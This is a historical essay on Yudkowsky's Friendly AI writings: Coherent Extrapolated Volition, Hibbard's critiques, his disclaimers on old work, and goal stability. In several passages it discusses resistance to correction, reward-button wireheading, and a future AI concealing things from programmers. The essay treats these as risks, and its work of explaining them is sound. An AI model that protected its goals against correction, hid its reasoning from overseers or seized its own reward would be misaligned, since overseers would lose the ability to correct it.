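A year after his exchange with Hibbard, Yudkowsky had a new account of what a Friendly AI should do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that the AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, where their wishes agree. He wrote the essay in May 2004 and first posted it on the SL4 wiki as "Collective Volition". In June he announced it in *Update to Friendly AI theory* (Yudkowsky, 2004), on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. He joked that if he heard no objections before the singularity, he would assume the whole human species was happy with the plan.

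Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's answer to only one of the three problems he identifies in building a Friendly AI, that of choosing something good for the AI to do. Another is keeping a well-specified goal fixed while the AI rewrites itself, which he thought fairly straightforward in theory. The hardest, in his view, is finding a way to state goals that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity. For example, if programmers reward an AI whenever users press a button to show that they are pleased, it might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its own reward. He warns that the essay doesn't explain how to build CEV.

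Yudkowsky kept to this division afterwards. In *Technical definitions of FAI*, a mailing-list message of January 2005, he lists translating an intention such as "implement the collective volition of humankind" into precise terms as a problem still to be solved. The last item on his list is "Intend something good."

### Volition and decision

The essay begins with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take A, but his volition is to have B, because he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. Someone who hands him A has done what he asked without helping him.

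It is harder to work out what Fred would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. Suppose he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. He would need years of education before he could answer, and he would have to settle moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. By the time he could write the code, he might seem like a stranger to his present self. He might also develop in several different ways, and each version of him might write a different AI. But some of his present wishes already apply. He wouldn't want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip is.

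The AI therefore needs a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a "dynamic", to work out Fred's volition from what it knows about him, perhaps including a complete scan of his brain. He describes the procedure only as "something complicated". He points out that calling a procedure volition-extrapolating doesn't make it so, since one could give the same name to a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves. He thought it hopeless to write the procedure as an ordinary computer program, so the programmers would have to teach it to an AI that was already generally intelligent.

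Yudkowsky did not want people to treat one another in this way. He thought humans were bad at predicting what others would want and too eager to interfere in their lives for their own good. If Fred had heard the argument and still disagreed, that should settle the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested. But Yudkowsky thought different precautions applied to a machine with the powers of a genie. He saw little moral difference between a machine that shot Fred and one that warned him his wish was deadly and then granted it anyway.

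### Extrapolating a wish

Yudkowsky describes four ways the AI should idealise people before working out what they want. The first is to suppose that they "knew more", as in the case of the boxes.

The second is that they "thought faster", which he stretches to include thinking better. Someone might plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would prefer a neat method that needed only three ropes and a teddy bear.

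The third is that they were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI finds that Fred hates Steve and has made up this reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI extrapolates a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. He uses "humane" for what humans wish they were, rather than what they are.

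The fourth condition is that people "had grown up farther together". People change by living with others, so the AI has to estimate how they would influence one another, including the social forces that make them kinder. It shouldn't predict what each would become "alone in a padded cell".

The AI should also count only those desires that a person would want it to count. This could become circular, so Yudkowsky insists that the AI ask its questions in a certain order. It can't begin by asking what Fred would mean by wisdom if he were wiser, because it doesn't yet know what "wiser" means to him. It can first ask what he would mean by wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, and then put the question again to the resulting Fred.

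Each step away from the real Fred makes the answer less certain. Yudkowsky proposes three measures of this, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. Fred might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, with no way to know in advance.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Fred might refuse a banana if he had one and complain indignantly if he didn't.
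- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. He would readily agree to a short-distance volition once he had heard the explanation. He would need long education and argument to accept a medium-distance one, and he would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

The box with the diamond is a short-distance case, and sparing Steve is a medium-distance one. When there is too much spread and muddle, a young AI must not guess. It should leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

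### Agreement and vetoes

The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. Coherence increases as more people agree and as their wishes grow stronger. It decreases as others disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. Unlike in a simple majority vote, Yudkowsky says, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might prevail over a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

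Yudkowsky gives no formula, but invented weights show how this could happen. Suppose the weak preference has a weight of 0.1 per person and the strong one 0.8. For every hundred people, the majority then counts for 60 × 0.1 = 6 and the minority for 10 × 0.8 = 8. The minority can therefore block the majority's wish, but not necessarily impose its own, because Yudkowsky thinks it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it.

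He applies the same caution to the AI's actions, requiring less agreement to prevent a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. This is reasonable, since a veto leaves far more of the future open than a positive choice does. Spread, muddle and distance should also weaken a "yes" much faster than a "no". In his example, there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

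Yudkowsky had reasons to expect some agreement. Many disputes rest on factual errors or poor thinking, which the idealisations should reduce, and hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, whereas the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, reinforce each other. But he accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent. In that case, he thought the programmers must not force an answer, though he would let the AI try a few variations, such as extrapolating further.

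He also hoped to need only a little agreement. He guessed that people would want the AI to give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave the rest to them. The AI might then not need to predict any individual in detail. For example, it might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity would agree with some proposal.

### A first procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky calls CEV an initial dynamic, meaning the first procedure the AI runs. It has to work well enough to determine what code humanity would want the AI to run, and the AI then runs that code instead. The replacement might be a better way of extrapolating volition, a constitution, or something nobody has thought of. If people turn out not to want an AI acting on their extrapolated wishes at all, the AI shuts itself down. The programmers therefore don't have to get everything right at the first attempt,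 but their first procedure must be able to handle an extremely complicated question.

Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI combines everyone's wishes instead of granting each person their own. If it started with separate individual volitions, nobody could later correct mistakes in the rules for how those volitions interact. A collective procedure can turn itself into an individual one, but not the other way round. Yudkowsky's hardest case is infants. An AI that followed only a six-month-old's own volition might never let the child become a human adult, because the goal of growing up comes from the baby's parents and genes, not from its own mind. He thought that keeping the child from becoming a human adult would be a terrible mistake, but he wanted humanity to decide.

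A collective procedure puts minorities at risk. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if only 20 per cent of people cared about kindness, even after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, or might exclude the kind 20 per cent from the process. He calls this "a real possibility". When a reader, Christian Rovner, said that this made him uncomfortable, Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about an inalienable right only from people who believe in it, and that programmers who wrote in such rights themselves would be taking over the world. He guessed that whatever humanity chose to replace the procedure would include a bill of rights, but he expected that if he drew up ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

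### The Last Judge

The programmers might want to look at the predicted outcome before they give up control. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at it and give a single yes or no.

He was uneasy about this because a good future might horrify a decent person, so a Last Judge could veto moral progress. The America of 2000 would have appalled many Americans of 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that.

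Yudkowsky left open whether a Last Judge was necessary. His general rule was to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. The programmers should therefore know, before releasing the AI, that it was significantly better than they were at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. He thought, but was not sure, that a finished theory would show whether this required a Last Judge.

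He was firmer about the programmers, who could stop the AI at any time before the final decision but could not adjust the result to their taste. After stopping it, they could try a different starting point, such as an idealised generic human with a push towards altruism, but he would allow only about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Searching sixteen outcomes for one they liked would give them 4 bits, and he would regard them as incompetent even if they saved the human species.

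### What was obsolete after two days

In the introduction, Yudkowsky jokes that the essay should stay current until late June, when he plans to have an unexpected insight. According to a note added to the text, it took two days. Halfway through, he announces that the essay is "already obsolete" and explains what he had got wrong.

Yudkowsky had confused two purposes for CEV. It could be an initial dynamic, a first procedure for finding out what humanity wants, or the AI could go on using it to run a world, which he calls a "Nice Place to Live". He had suggested extra rules for such a world, for example that the AI should set a small number of universal background conditions, few enough for people to learn, and leave the details of their lives alone. He now thought that such rules did not belong in the initial dynamic, because they were guesses, made it more complicated, and would be hard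 to remove later. If people wanted them, a decent initial dynamic should be able to work that out.

Yudkowsky moved his rules about coherence and influence into the same category. These rules let a strong minority block a weak majority and require more agreement for a "yes" than for a "no". They may suit a world that people live in, but they could also prevent humanity from replacing a poor first procedure, because if every change requires compromise, so does removing that requirement. He now thought a sufficiently strong win might have to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic completely, and he would keep the old rules in it only if they didn't interfere with that.

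The correction therefore weakens the part of the plan that a nervous reader would probably find most reassuring. The difference between volition and decision, the four idealisations, and the AI's power to replace its first procedure all remain, and that power matters more than before. Yudkowsky judged that the text still wasn't too far wrong, and he left the old passages in to show that he was still working on the problem. Traces of the old rules also remain elsewhere in the essay. In the answers to readers at the end, he still wants the AI to respect vetoes from people's distant future selves.

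He also complains that everything he tried to write in the previous three years was out of date by the time he published it. That period goes back roughly to *Creating Friendly AI*. He says he may scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

### The case against a list of principles

In much of the essay, Yudkowsky attacks direct specification, such as giving an AI "Four Great Moral Principles", ten commandments, or Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. He complains that people who propose this never ask what happens if they have chosen the wrong principles, or if humanity outgrows the right ones. People still remember when black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and moral opinion has changed since then. He thinks something now considered normal will one day look just as bad, and his candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

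He also argues that a list leaves out most of what people care about. To simplify, suppose that the value a person places on an outcome x is a sum of separate parts:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Each part stands for a human drive. Yudkowsky says there are hundreds of them, and 245 is only an illustration. Ten principles give the AI, at best, rough copies of the first ten parts, V₁ to V₁₀. The AI goes wrong wherever a copy differs from the original, and it gives no weight to the other 235.

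Suppose, for example, that V₁ is a perfect copy of the wish for safety, but the list leaves out liberty. Suppose also that plan A scores 9 for safety and 8 for liberty, while plan B scores 10 for safety and 0 for liberty. A person who cares about both prefers A, by 17 to 10, but the AI chooses B. Yudkowsky compares this outcome to *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story in which robots protect people from harm and distress but care nothing for their freedom.

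Yudkowsky concedes that human psychology doesn't run on utility functions, but his argument requires only a powerful optimizer with an incomplete goal. Such a machine will give up any amount of what the goal omits for a little more of what it includes. He thinks actual proposals are worse than the example, because they give the AI ten sentences instead of ten drives. The sentences sound good to people who already have the drives and can fill in the meaning. He therefore expects that a real attempt would kill everyone long before anyone noticed a loss of liberty.

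Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that programmers have no right to a larger say than anyone else. He imagines al-Qaeda members who are skilled enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, and asks what they would advise an atheist who was building one. Telling the atheist to obey the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't. They could tell him to distrust his present self, to ask what he would want if he knew more, and to include the rest of the world. Yudkowsky would give them the same advice, so he follows it himself.

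The thought experiment works only for people who fear their own errors more than they want to get their own way. Yudkowsky asks whether AI projects that pass this test would still have anything to fight over, and says he doesn't know.

### From the 2001 design to CEV

In the essay, Yudkowsky says that he never, "not once", made the mistake of proposing a list of rules. He writes that his mistake was a blunder about morality at sixteen, the one that led to the 1997 goal system, and that he did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty. He then asked what would happen if the programmers got the goal wrong, and how to make it correctable. He says that he flinched from deciding what the goal should contain and "took refuge" in the structure of the AI.

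The 2001 document supports him, since it explicitly rejects lists of prohibitions. But he writes that his younger self did not get the theory right on the first try, "not even close", though he can see the foundations of extrapolated volition in it. So he had rejected the 2001 design well before the blog essays of 2008. As in those essays, he doesn't say which mechanism would have failed.

The source of the AI's values changed less than one might expect. The AI of 2001 starts with its programmers' statements and looks for the causes behind them, but Yudkowsky already wanted it to end up independent of the programmers. He describes a person as having three layers: features that nearly all humans share, abilities and emotional strengths that vary along a bell curve, and personal beliefs. The AI was to base its final values on the first two layers and leave out the programmer's personality.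 It would lay all of humanity's shared traits over one another, so that selfish wishes, which favour a different person each time, would weaken while altruistic ones grew stronger. Yudkowsky compared this to a laser, as he did again in CEV three years later.

In the 2004 design, the AI no longer has to infer its goal from what its programmers say, because the goal refers directly to humanity. The AI models each person's whole mind, including beliefs, and works out how that person would develop. On 12 June 2004, after a member of the SL4 list described collective volition as data for the AI to use, Yudkowsky admitted that his wording had been confusing, but insisted that the AI "defines itself as an approximation to collective volition". This definition resembles external reference semantics, except that the AI of 2001 aimed at whatever its programmers had been trying to convey. In 2004 Yudkowsky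 at least specifies which question about humanity would determine the AI's goal.

A larger change was in whose judgement counts. If the AI of 2001 had no other guidance, it was to decide as its programmers would, or as an idealised human would ask it to. Yudkowsky reserved a majority vote of humanity for the most basic questions of fairness. In his example, one child wants all of a candy bar and another wants to split it evenly. Giving the greedy child three-quarters would not be a fair compromise, and if 95 per cent of humanity agrees that half each is fair, the rest can't outvote them. In CEV, everyone now alive counts from the start, and the programmers have no special vote.

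Yudkowsky had also become less sure about individual freedom. In both documents he credits Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* with prompting him to think about volition. In 2001 he used volition mainly to mean what people ask for and consent to, and he thought it might be the only part of Friendliness that matters. He described a possible future where nobody could enter or alter another person's "memory partition", or living space, without permission. In 2004 he wrote that he "used to be" a libertarian of this kind but was no longer certain, because a world in which nobody could affect anyone without consent would lose a great deal of human nature.

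The 2004 design also relies less on programmers to correct the AI's errors. The 2001 design depended on them for this at first. In 2004 the young AI still calls a programmer when it is confused, but the main safeguard is the extrapolation. "If we scream, the rules change," Yudkowsky writes, and if the AI can predict that people will scream later, the rules change now. But the AI also uses extrapolation to look for its own mistakes. If it extrapolates people badly, it may also fail to predict that they would object, which leaves the off switch as the only protection.

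### Hibbard's second critique

Members of the SL4 list were still discussing the idea more than a year later. In August 2005 *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, a message to the list, explored the idea's properties while calling all such ideas "highly science-fictional". It suggested that by the time anyone could build the machine, humanity would probably have handed power to its descendants or realised that it never had any.

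Hibbard took the proposal more seriously in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (December 2005). He called it an improvement on the guidelines he had criticised in 2003, because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken". His praise was generous. Yudkowsky had replaced those words with questions about what people would want, which at least concern human minds, but he had not defined how to answer them.

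Hibbard found that several of the old faults remained. The AI still had to be very intelligent before it could discover its values, and Yudkowsky still didn't say what would motivate it until then. Hibbard was right about the second point. Yudkowsky writes in the essay of teaching an AI to extrapolate volition, but he doesn't say what the AI wants while it learns.

Hibbard also repeated that the institute confused a theory of intelligence with a theory of Friendliness. He argued that any intelligent system predicts the future to serve its values, so extrapolation does not set a safe one apart. Without extrapolation, he thought, CEV looked much like his own plan, which combined everyone's happiness into one value and gave extra weight to unhappiness. But Hibbard's AI predicts how happy people will be, while Yudkowsky's predicts what they would come to want, which might not be to be made as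 happy as possible.

Hibbard also accused Yudkowsky of inconsistency for mocking the idea of an AI that learns from smiles while expecting his own AI to notice when people scream. He asked how it would recognise human emotions if other systems couldn't. This criticism takes the scream too literally, since the AI is supposed to model people's minds and predict their objections. Still, Hibbard was right that the essay doesn't explain how it would do this reliably.

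Two of Hibbard's new objections are weaker. The first was that the theory assumes a "final" state of human history. Yudkowsky does write of final dynamics, but he hoped that CEV would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and he didn't expect people to use it forever. The second was to the institute's plan to prove that the AI's main goal would never change. Hibbard cited Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system of sufficient power leaves some truths unprovable. The theorem doesn't imply that the stability of the AI's goal would be one of them, and Hibbard asked only that the institute address the problem.

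He thought CEV would probably fail to converge. The AI can predict only a range of possible futures, and there may be no single volition that fits them all. Yudkowsky had allowed for this by asking only for agreement on limited measures, but he had no evidence that people would agree even on those.

Hibbard's most damaging criticism concerned what the government and rival developers would do. In 2003 he had called the institute's neglect of politics "a fundamental error", and he now added that the institute was unlikely to build the first true AI, given competitors such as Google, IBM and the US Department of Defense. If it did, he expected the government to take over the project. And if the AI found no coherent volition and shut itself down, nothing would stop someone else from building a superintelligence by other means. Yudkowsky had written that the programmers could always say no and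 leave humanity "no worse off than before". But he also held that careless projects were plentiful and that faster computers were making their work easier every year, so humanity would still be in danger after a safe shutdown.

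## How the old documents were marked obsolete, and who disagreed

Yudkowsky began labelling his own documents obsolete in 2000 or 2001, before he had finished *Creating Friendly AI*. He later put warnings on his website that covered everything he had written before a certain date. The Singularity Institute kept offering the 2001 design to readers, and some of his colleagues thought it was still worth reading.

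Some of the warnings explain more than others. A reader who is told only that a text is out of date doesn't learn which idea failed or why.

### The plan of 1999

One of the earliest notices, and the most informative, is on *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999). The document set out how to create a mind smarter than any human by 2010, or preferably by 2005, before nanotechnological weapons could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky doubted that a private team could work fast enough, so he wanted volunteers to develop the core of the AI as open-source software and companies to build an industry around it. The first products would help programmers find bugs and write software more cheaply, and the profits would attract more people to the work.

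In a copy he last modified on 25 April 2001, Yudkowsky warns that much of the plan has become obsolete since the institute's creation in July 2000. He writes that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the institute had no current plans for open-source development, and that a private research team would build the seed AI in three stages. The sections on how to set up an institute were out of date because one now existed. He explains that he understood seed AI better and might need fewer resources than he had thought. If the problem turned out to be harder, the old strategy would still be "a valid fallback plan".

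So Yudkowsky dropped these parts of the plan because he had become more optimistic. He doesn't mention safety in the notice, and he doesn't retract the plan's worst fault, the assumption that the AI will improve itself until "it can decide what to do next". That is the idea behind the 1997 goal system, and he later concluded that it would have killed everyone. He also doesn't single out the passage telling supporters to be ready to oppose regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passes.

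### The Singularitarian Principles

On 19 April 2001, six days before that last change to the plan, Yudkowsky revised *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a statement of what supporters of the singularity have in common. That version has no warning on it. About ten years later, a commenter on LessWrong, the community blog that now hosts most of Yudkowsky's essays, mentioned a big "obsolete" warning at the top. The commenter thought the ostensible reason for it was just a few sentences in favour of "the Singularity" rather than a "friendly Singularity".

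A larger problem is that the text's definition of a Singularitarian doesn't specify the goals of the intelligence to be created. Yudkowsky defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable and who works to that end. One of the four defining principles, "Globalism", requires supporters to share the fate of the rest of humanity, but they may believe that the singularity will exterminate humanity and go on to better things, provided they expect it to exterminate them too. The text presents Friendly AI as one version of the singularity, in which an enormous force "might still respect" the choices of individuals.

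Yudkowsky's discussion of the best possible future is more troubling. He considers superintelligences that have no reason to be fond of humanity and break people up into spare atoms. He writes that perhaps the machines would be right, and people who understood the issues would agree with them and commit suicide.

He also recalls a time when he was sure that a superintelligent mind would be "super-ethical", and adds in brackets that this is "probably true". He now doubts whether such ethics would look like kindness and love to a human. He says that the invention of Friendly AI has made things more complicated, so he probably wrote or revised this passage not long before April 2001. Yet in November 2000 he had told a mailing list that he had got over believing in objective morality. The passage supports his later recollection that he gave up the old theory piece by piece and still held part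 of it in 2001.

The warning was justified, and deleting a few sentences would not have removed the need for it, because Yudkowsky had based the definition on creating a superintelligence, whatever its goals.

### Three general disclaimers

Yudkowsky also disowned his early work as a whole. In an early form of his home page disclaimer, quoted by a LessWrong reader, he called most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete" and said visitors should assume that a different person of the same name had written anything from 2001 or earlier. He described writing from 2002–2003 as "an iffy call".

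On a later version of the home page, Yudkowsky explains that his parents adopted technology early and that he has been online since he was young. He still attributes anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier to a different person, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." He no longer mentions 2002 and 2003. He lists his employer as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so this version dates from 2013 or later.

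Yudkowsky gives a different cutoff on another page of the same site, which introduces his work on AI. He writes there that he considers everything dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". It is hard to say when he wrote this. The page also has the institute's new name on it, but in one entry he still expects a book to come out in late 2006, so he must have written parts of the page years apart.

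The three cut-offs treat his work differently:

| Notice | *Creating Friendly AI* (June 2001) | *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) | Replies to Hibbard (May 2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier home page | Disowned | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Later home page | Disowned | Not covered | Not covered |
| Page on his AI work | Obsolete | Obsolete | Not covered |

The end of 2002 is the cutoff for obsolete documents that best fits Yudkowsky's own history, because *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates his realisation about the 1997 goal system to late 2002. But he doesn't apply the cutoff strictly, since on the same page he still finds some merit in *Levels of Organization*.

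None of the disclaimers distinguishes the 1997 goal system from the 2001 design or specifies a fault in either. The reader who quoted the early wording noticed this and asked which ideas Yudkowsky had given up and what had replaced them, since most of his important writing on AI seemed to be old.

Another reader answered with a thought experiment about two superintelligences that are identical except that one has a little gnome at the start of its decision procedure, who changes "maximise value" to "minimise value". The two machines are equally intelligent but do opposite things, so intelligence alone can't guarantee that a machine will do what is right.

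This is a good argument against the 1997 goal system, but it doesn't apply to the 2001 design, in which Yudkowsky no longer relied on intelligence to supply the goal. The reader had asked about his old work in general, but the answer covered only the 1997 system.

The explanation that he was very young also fits the 1997 goal system better than it fits *Creating Friendly AI*, which he published at 21. He was a teenager when he defended the goal system to Bostrom.

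### What he did with individual essays

Yudkowsky sometimes labelled individual essays obsolete as well. He moved *Staring into the Singularity*, from 1996, into a folder named "obsolete" on his website. He marked *Singularity Fun Theory*, from January 2002, as obsoleted by a later sequence of essays.

*Singularity Fun Theory* asks, among other things, how a mind that could inspect and redesign itself would avoid boredom. If it watched its own smallest operations, they would look mechanical and repetitive. Yudkowsky answers that the mind should redesign itself so that predictability at that level doesn't make its conscious experience boring. Readers can learn from the label marking the document obsolete where to find his newer views, but not whether he still accepts this answer.

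Yudkowsky nevertheless includes an entry on this theory of fun in the main list on the page about his AI work. He puts *Levels of Organization* and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* under "Older Essays", and describes the latter as a "stab" at saying what people might want a Friendly AI to do if they knew how to build one. *Creating Friendly AI* is on neither list.

### The 2001 design on the institute's site

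In about 2011, the FAQ on the institute's (SIAI's) site still linked to *Creating Friendly AI* (CFAI). A reader who followed the link started a LessWrong thread, *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*. The FAQ seemed to have been updated recently, but the document looked dated and many of its links were dead, including the one to a printable version. The reader wondered why nobody had maintained it, and whether something so long and so old was worth reading.

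By then CEV was about seven years old, and Yudkowsky had published the essays on his change of mind roughly three years earlier. The reader's questions suggest that the institute had not put a clear warning on the document.

The institute later reissued it as a formatted report under the name MIRI, so the reissue dates from 2013 or later. An archived copy from November 2018 has no warning on the title page, in the abstract or in the preface. In the preface, Yudkowsky still "highly" recommends reading the whole text to anyone who needs "well-grounded knowledge of the subject". In a tribute above this recommendation, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls the text the most intelligent writing about AI he has read in many years.

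When the institute reissued the document, it replaced the old contact details in the preface with its new email address and a link to its current donations page, but it did not add that the author had disowned the contents. These changes weaken the innocent explanation for the omission, which is that people who reissue a historical document usually leave the wording alone. The document does keep its original date and version number.

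The institute's Guidelines on Friendly AI seem to have lapsed more quietly. Hibbard's critique of May 2003 treats them as the institute's current position, but by December 2005 he was calling them its "previous" guidelines. The reissued preface still describes them as "our recommendations", but its links go to web-archive copies from July 2011, so the institute had probably taken the originals down.

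### Colleagues and readers

One participant in *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ* answered whether to read the document by saying that Yudkowsky said no, Michael Anissimov disagreed, and "Starglider" had a detailed criticism. In 2005, Anissimov was the institute's advocacy director, and Starglider, whose real name was Michael Wilson, was one of its researchers.

Wilson's criticism would be valuable because neither Yudkowsky's disclaimers nor his 2008 essays identify a mechanism in the 2001 design that would have failed. But the participant linked to it without describing the argument, and no copy has turned up, so there is no way to tell whether Wilson objected to external reference semantics, the single supergoal or something else.

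A different participant said that, put simply, the document was obsolete and CEV had largely replaced it. The participant described the institute's thinking as fluid and said no single paper represented it, but that there was general agreement that an AI should in some way extrapolate what people want instead of carrying out their literal wishes. For more recent thinking, the participant recommended a draft paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm.

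This is only partly right. Yudkowsky introduces the 2004 essay as an update to the part of the theory about the AI's objective. Much of *Creating Friendly AI* is about other problems, with sections on detecting mistakes in layers, injunctions, a hardware "flight recorder" and government policy. A new account of the objective doesn't replace any of these. The contrast with literal wishes doesn't set CEV apart from the 2001 design either, since Yudkowsky had already wanted the AI to look behind its programmers' words for what they meant.

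According to one participant, who agreed that the document was obsolete, a few people at the institute thought it contained important points that nobody had made elsewhere, and preferred its presentation of some points to the one in CEV. The participant declined to name these people or identify the points.

Other readers were more specific. One singled out the section on anthropomorphism, where Yudkowsky traces resentment to human evolution and sees no reason to expect it in an AI. Another reader didn't know whether the institute still stood by the document, but thought it answered many questions even if its central method was flawed. One example was whether it would be safer to ban AI research altogether. (In the table of contents, Yudkowsky puts a minus sign beside both regulation and relinquishment, which means giving up a technology, and a plus sign beside selective support for projects.)

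These parts don't depend on the design, so they could be right even though it failed. For example, whether external reference semantics would work has no bearing on an argument about where resentment comes from. A warning that covers everything before 2002 doesn't separate the material that depends on the design from the material that doesn't.

The same reader also thought the document looked like a first attempt, without the mathematical rigour that the institute now seemed to want. In 2008, Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint about his early ideas. The person who had asked about the document decided to keep reading but still wondered how it differed from the institute's current direction, and nobody in the thread listed the differences.

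The warmest defence came from a participant who said everyone should read *Creating Friendly AI*. They described it as the work of a brilliant novice who tackled the problem from scratch and made many specific suggestions, more than much of the literature on machine ethics offered. They also argued that readers needed to know the 2001 proposals to understand the motives for CEV. This argument has some merit, since parts of the 2001 design reappear in the 2004 essay. Another commenter credited the document with inspiring them to work on Friendly AI, and doubted that CEV or Yudkowsky's blog essays would have had as strong an effect.

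One participant thought Yudkowsky was protecting his reputation, and called this "brand control." The participant said Yudkowsky had condemned, deleted or refused to release a great deal of excellent work, including short introductions on the institute's website and a piece called *Algernon's Law*. The participant cited the warning on *The Singularitarian Principles* as another example.

That is a poor example, given what the text says about extermination. The 2008 essays, in which Yudkowsky drew attention to the most embarrassing mistake of his career, also count against the charge, as does the institute's decision to reissue *Creating Friendly AI*. The charge is stronger against the deletions, because readers can judge whether a document deserves its warning but have to take his word about a text he has removed.

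## Goal stability, from early confidence to formal obstacles

Yudkowsky's disclaimers don't explain what was wrong with *Creating Friendly AI*, but later work by him and his institute tests one of its main claims. In 2001 he held that an AI could keep its goals while repeatedly rewriting its own code, and still let its programmers correct those goals. These two abilities are in tension, because an agent that protects its goals has a reason to resist anyone who wants to change them.

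### Why a Friendly AI would keep its goals

In 2001 Yudkowsky asked why an AI that could change anything about itself would not change what it wanted. He answered, "Because a Friendly AI wouldn't want to modify the goal system." He reasoned that it would judge a change to its goals by the same test as any other change to itself, and that an unFriendly goal would probably lead to unFriendly actions.

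He also expected the AI to repair damage to itself. If someone replaced a fast sorting algorithm in its code with a slow one, an AI that wanted to become more intelligent would switch back when it noticed. Even if someone erased its memory of the fast algorithm, it would eventually invent that algorithm again. "Perturb the design, and the design will swiftly return to the norm," he wrote. The example concerns code and subgoals, but he wanted the supergoal to recover from errors in the same way.

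For this to work, the AI's code can have no more authority than its programmers' typed statements. In Yudkowsky's example, writing a craving for ice cream into the source code has no more effect than typing at the console that the AI ought to crave ice cream, so the code changes nothing if the typed statement wouldn't persuade the AI.

Yudkowsky admitted that the AI could not recover if it lost its whole Friendly philosophy and kept only a record of what the programmers had typed. It would have no reason to care about the record. He conceded that Friendliness was unstable in this ultimate sense, and hoped that such an AI would shut down in an orderly way. For smaller errors he relied on "renormalization", in which the whole goal system judges its own parts and history. A stray principle would clash with many others, and the AI would remove it. He concluded that an AI with enough correct content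 could handle any moral problem that a human could. But as of April 2001 he had only recently come to this view, and he called it "still very tentative".

The argument shows at most that the AI would try to keep its goals. It might still misjudge a rewrite and change its goals by accident. Yudkowsky saw part of this risk and warns in a footnote that habit must never creep into the AI's decisions about its own goal system, because an error there could be catastrophic. The argument also applies to bad goals, since an AI that wants to make paperclips would not want to lose that goal either. A great deal therefore depends on whether the AI accepts correction.

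Yudkowsky thought a young Friendly AI would support safeguards on itself, because it would judge itself as it would judge any other machine. It would recommend safeguards for a similar AI that was new and untested, so it should recommend them for itself too. He applied this reasoning to a rule against hiding anything from the programmers. A future version of the AI might come to believe that concealment was justified. If the present AI knows nothing else about that version, it should conclude that a malfunction is more likely than a good reason for concealment. It should therefore help build a log of its thoughts that its future self can't alter. Yudkowsky limited this reasoning to young AIs.

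### From "relatively straightforward" to a billion rewrites

In 2004 Yudkowsky replaced his account of what the AI should want, but he was still confident about goal stability. In his essay on coherent extrapolated volition, he calls keeping a well-specified target fixed in a self-modifying AI "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", though he doesn't give the solution. He also distinguishes stability from safety. His list of ways to wipe out humanity includes a self-improving AI whose target never changes, but whose makers did not understand the target they had chosen.

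Four years later, Yudkowsky (2008) asked for much more in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions written during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He wrote that a Friendly AI should never make a change that might alter its values, and that its methods should allow "a billion sequential self-modifications without losing the guarantee". The guarantee would cover the AI's internal criterion for choosing actions, not the effects of those actions on the world.

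If each rewrite has an independent chance ε of corrupting the AI's goal, the chance that the goal survives a billion rewrites is (1 − ε)^1,000,000,000, or roughly e^(−1,000,000,000 × ε). With a risk of one in a billion per rewrite, the goal survives only about 37 per cent of the time. For a 99 per cent chance of survival, the risk per rewrite must be no more than about one in a hundred billion. No realistic amount of testing could establish a risk that low, which helps explain why Yudkowsky turned to mathematical proof.

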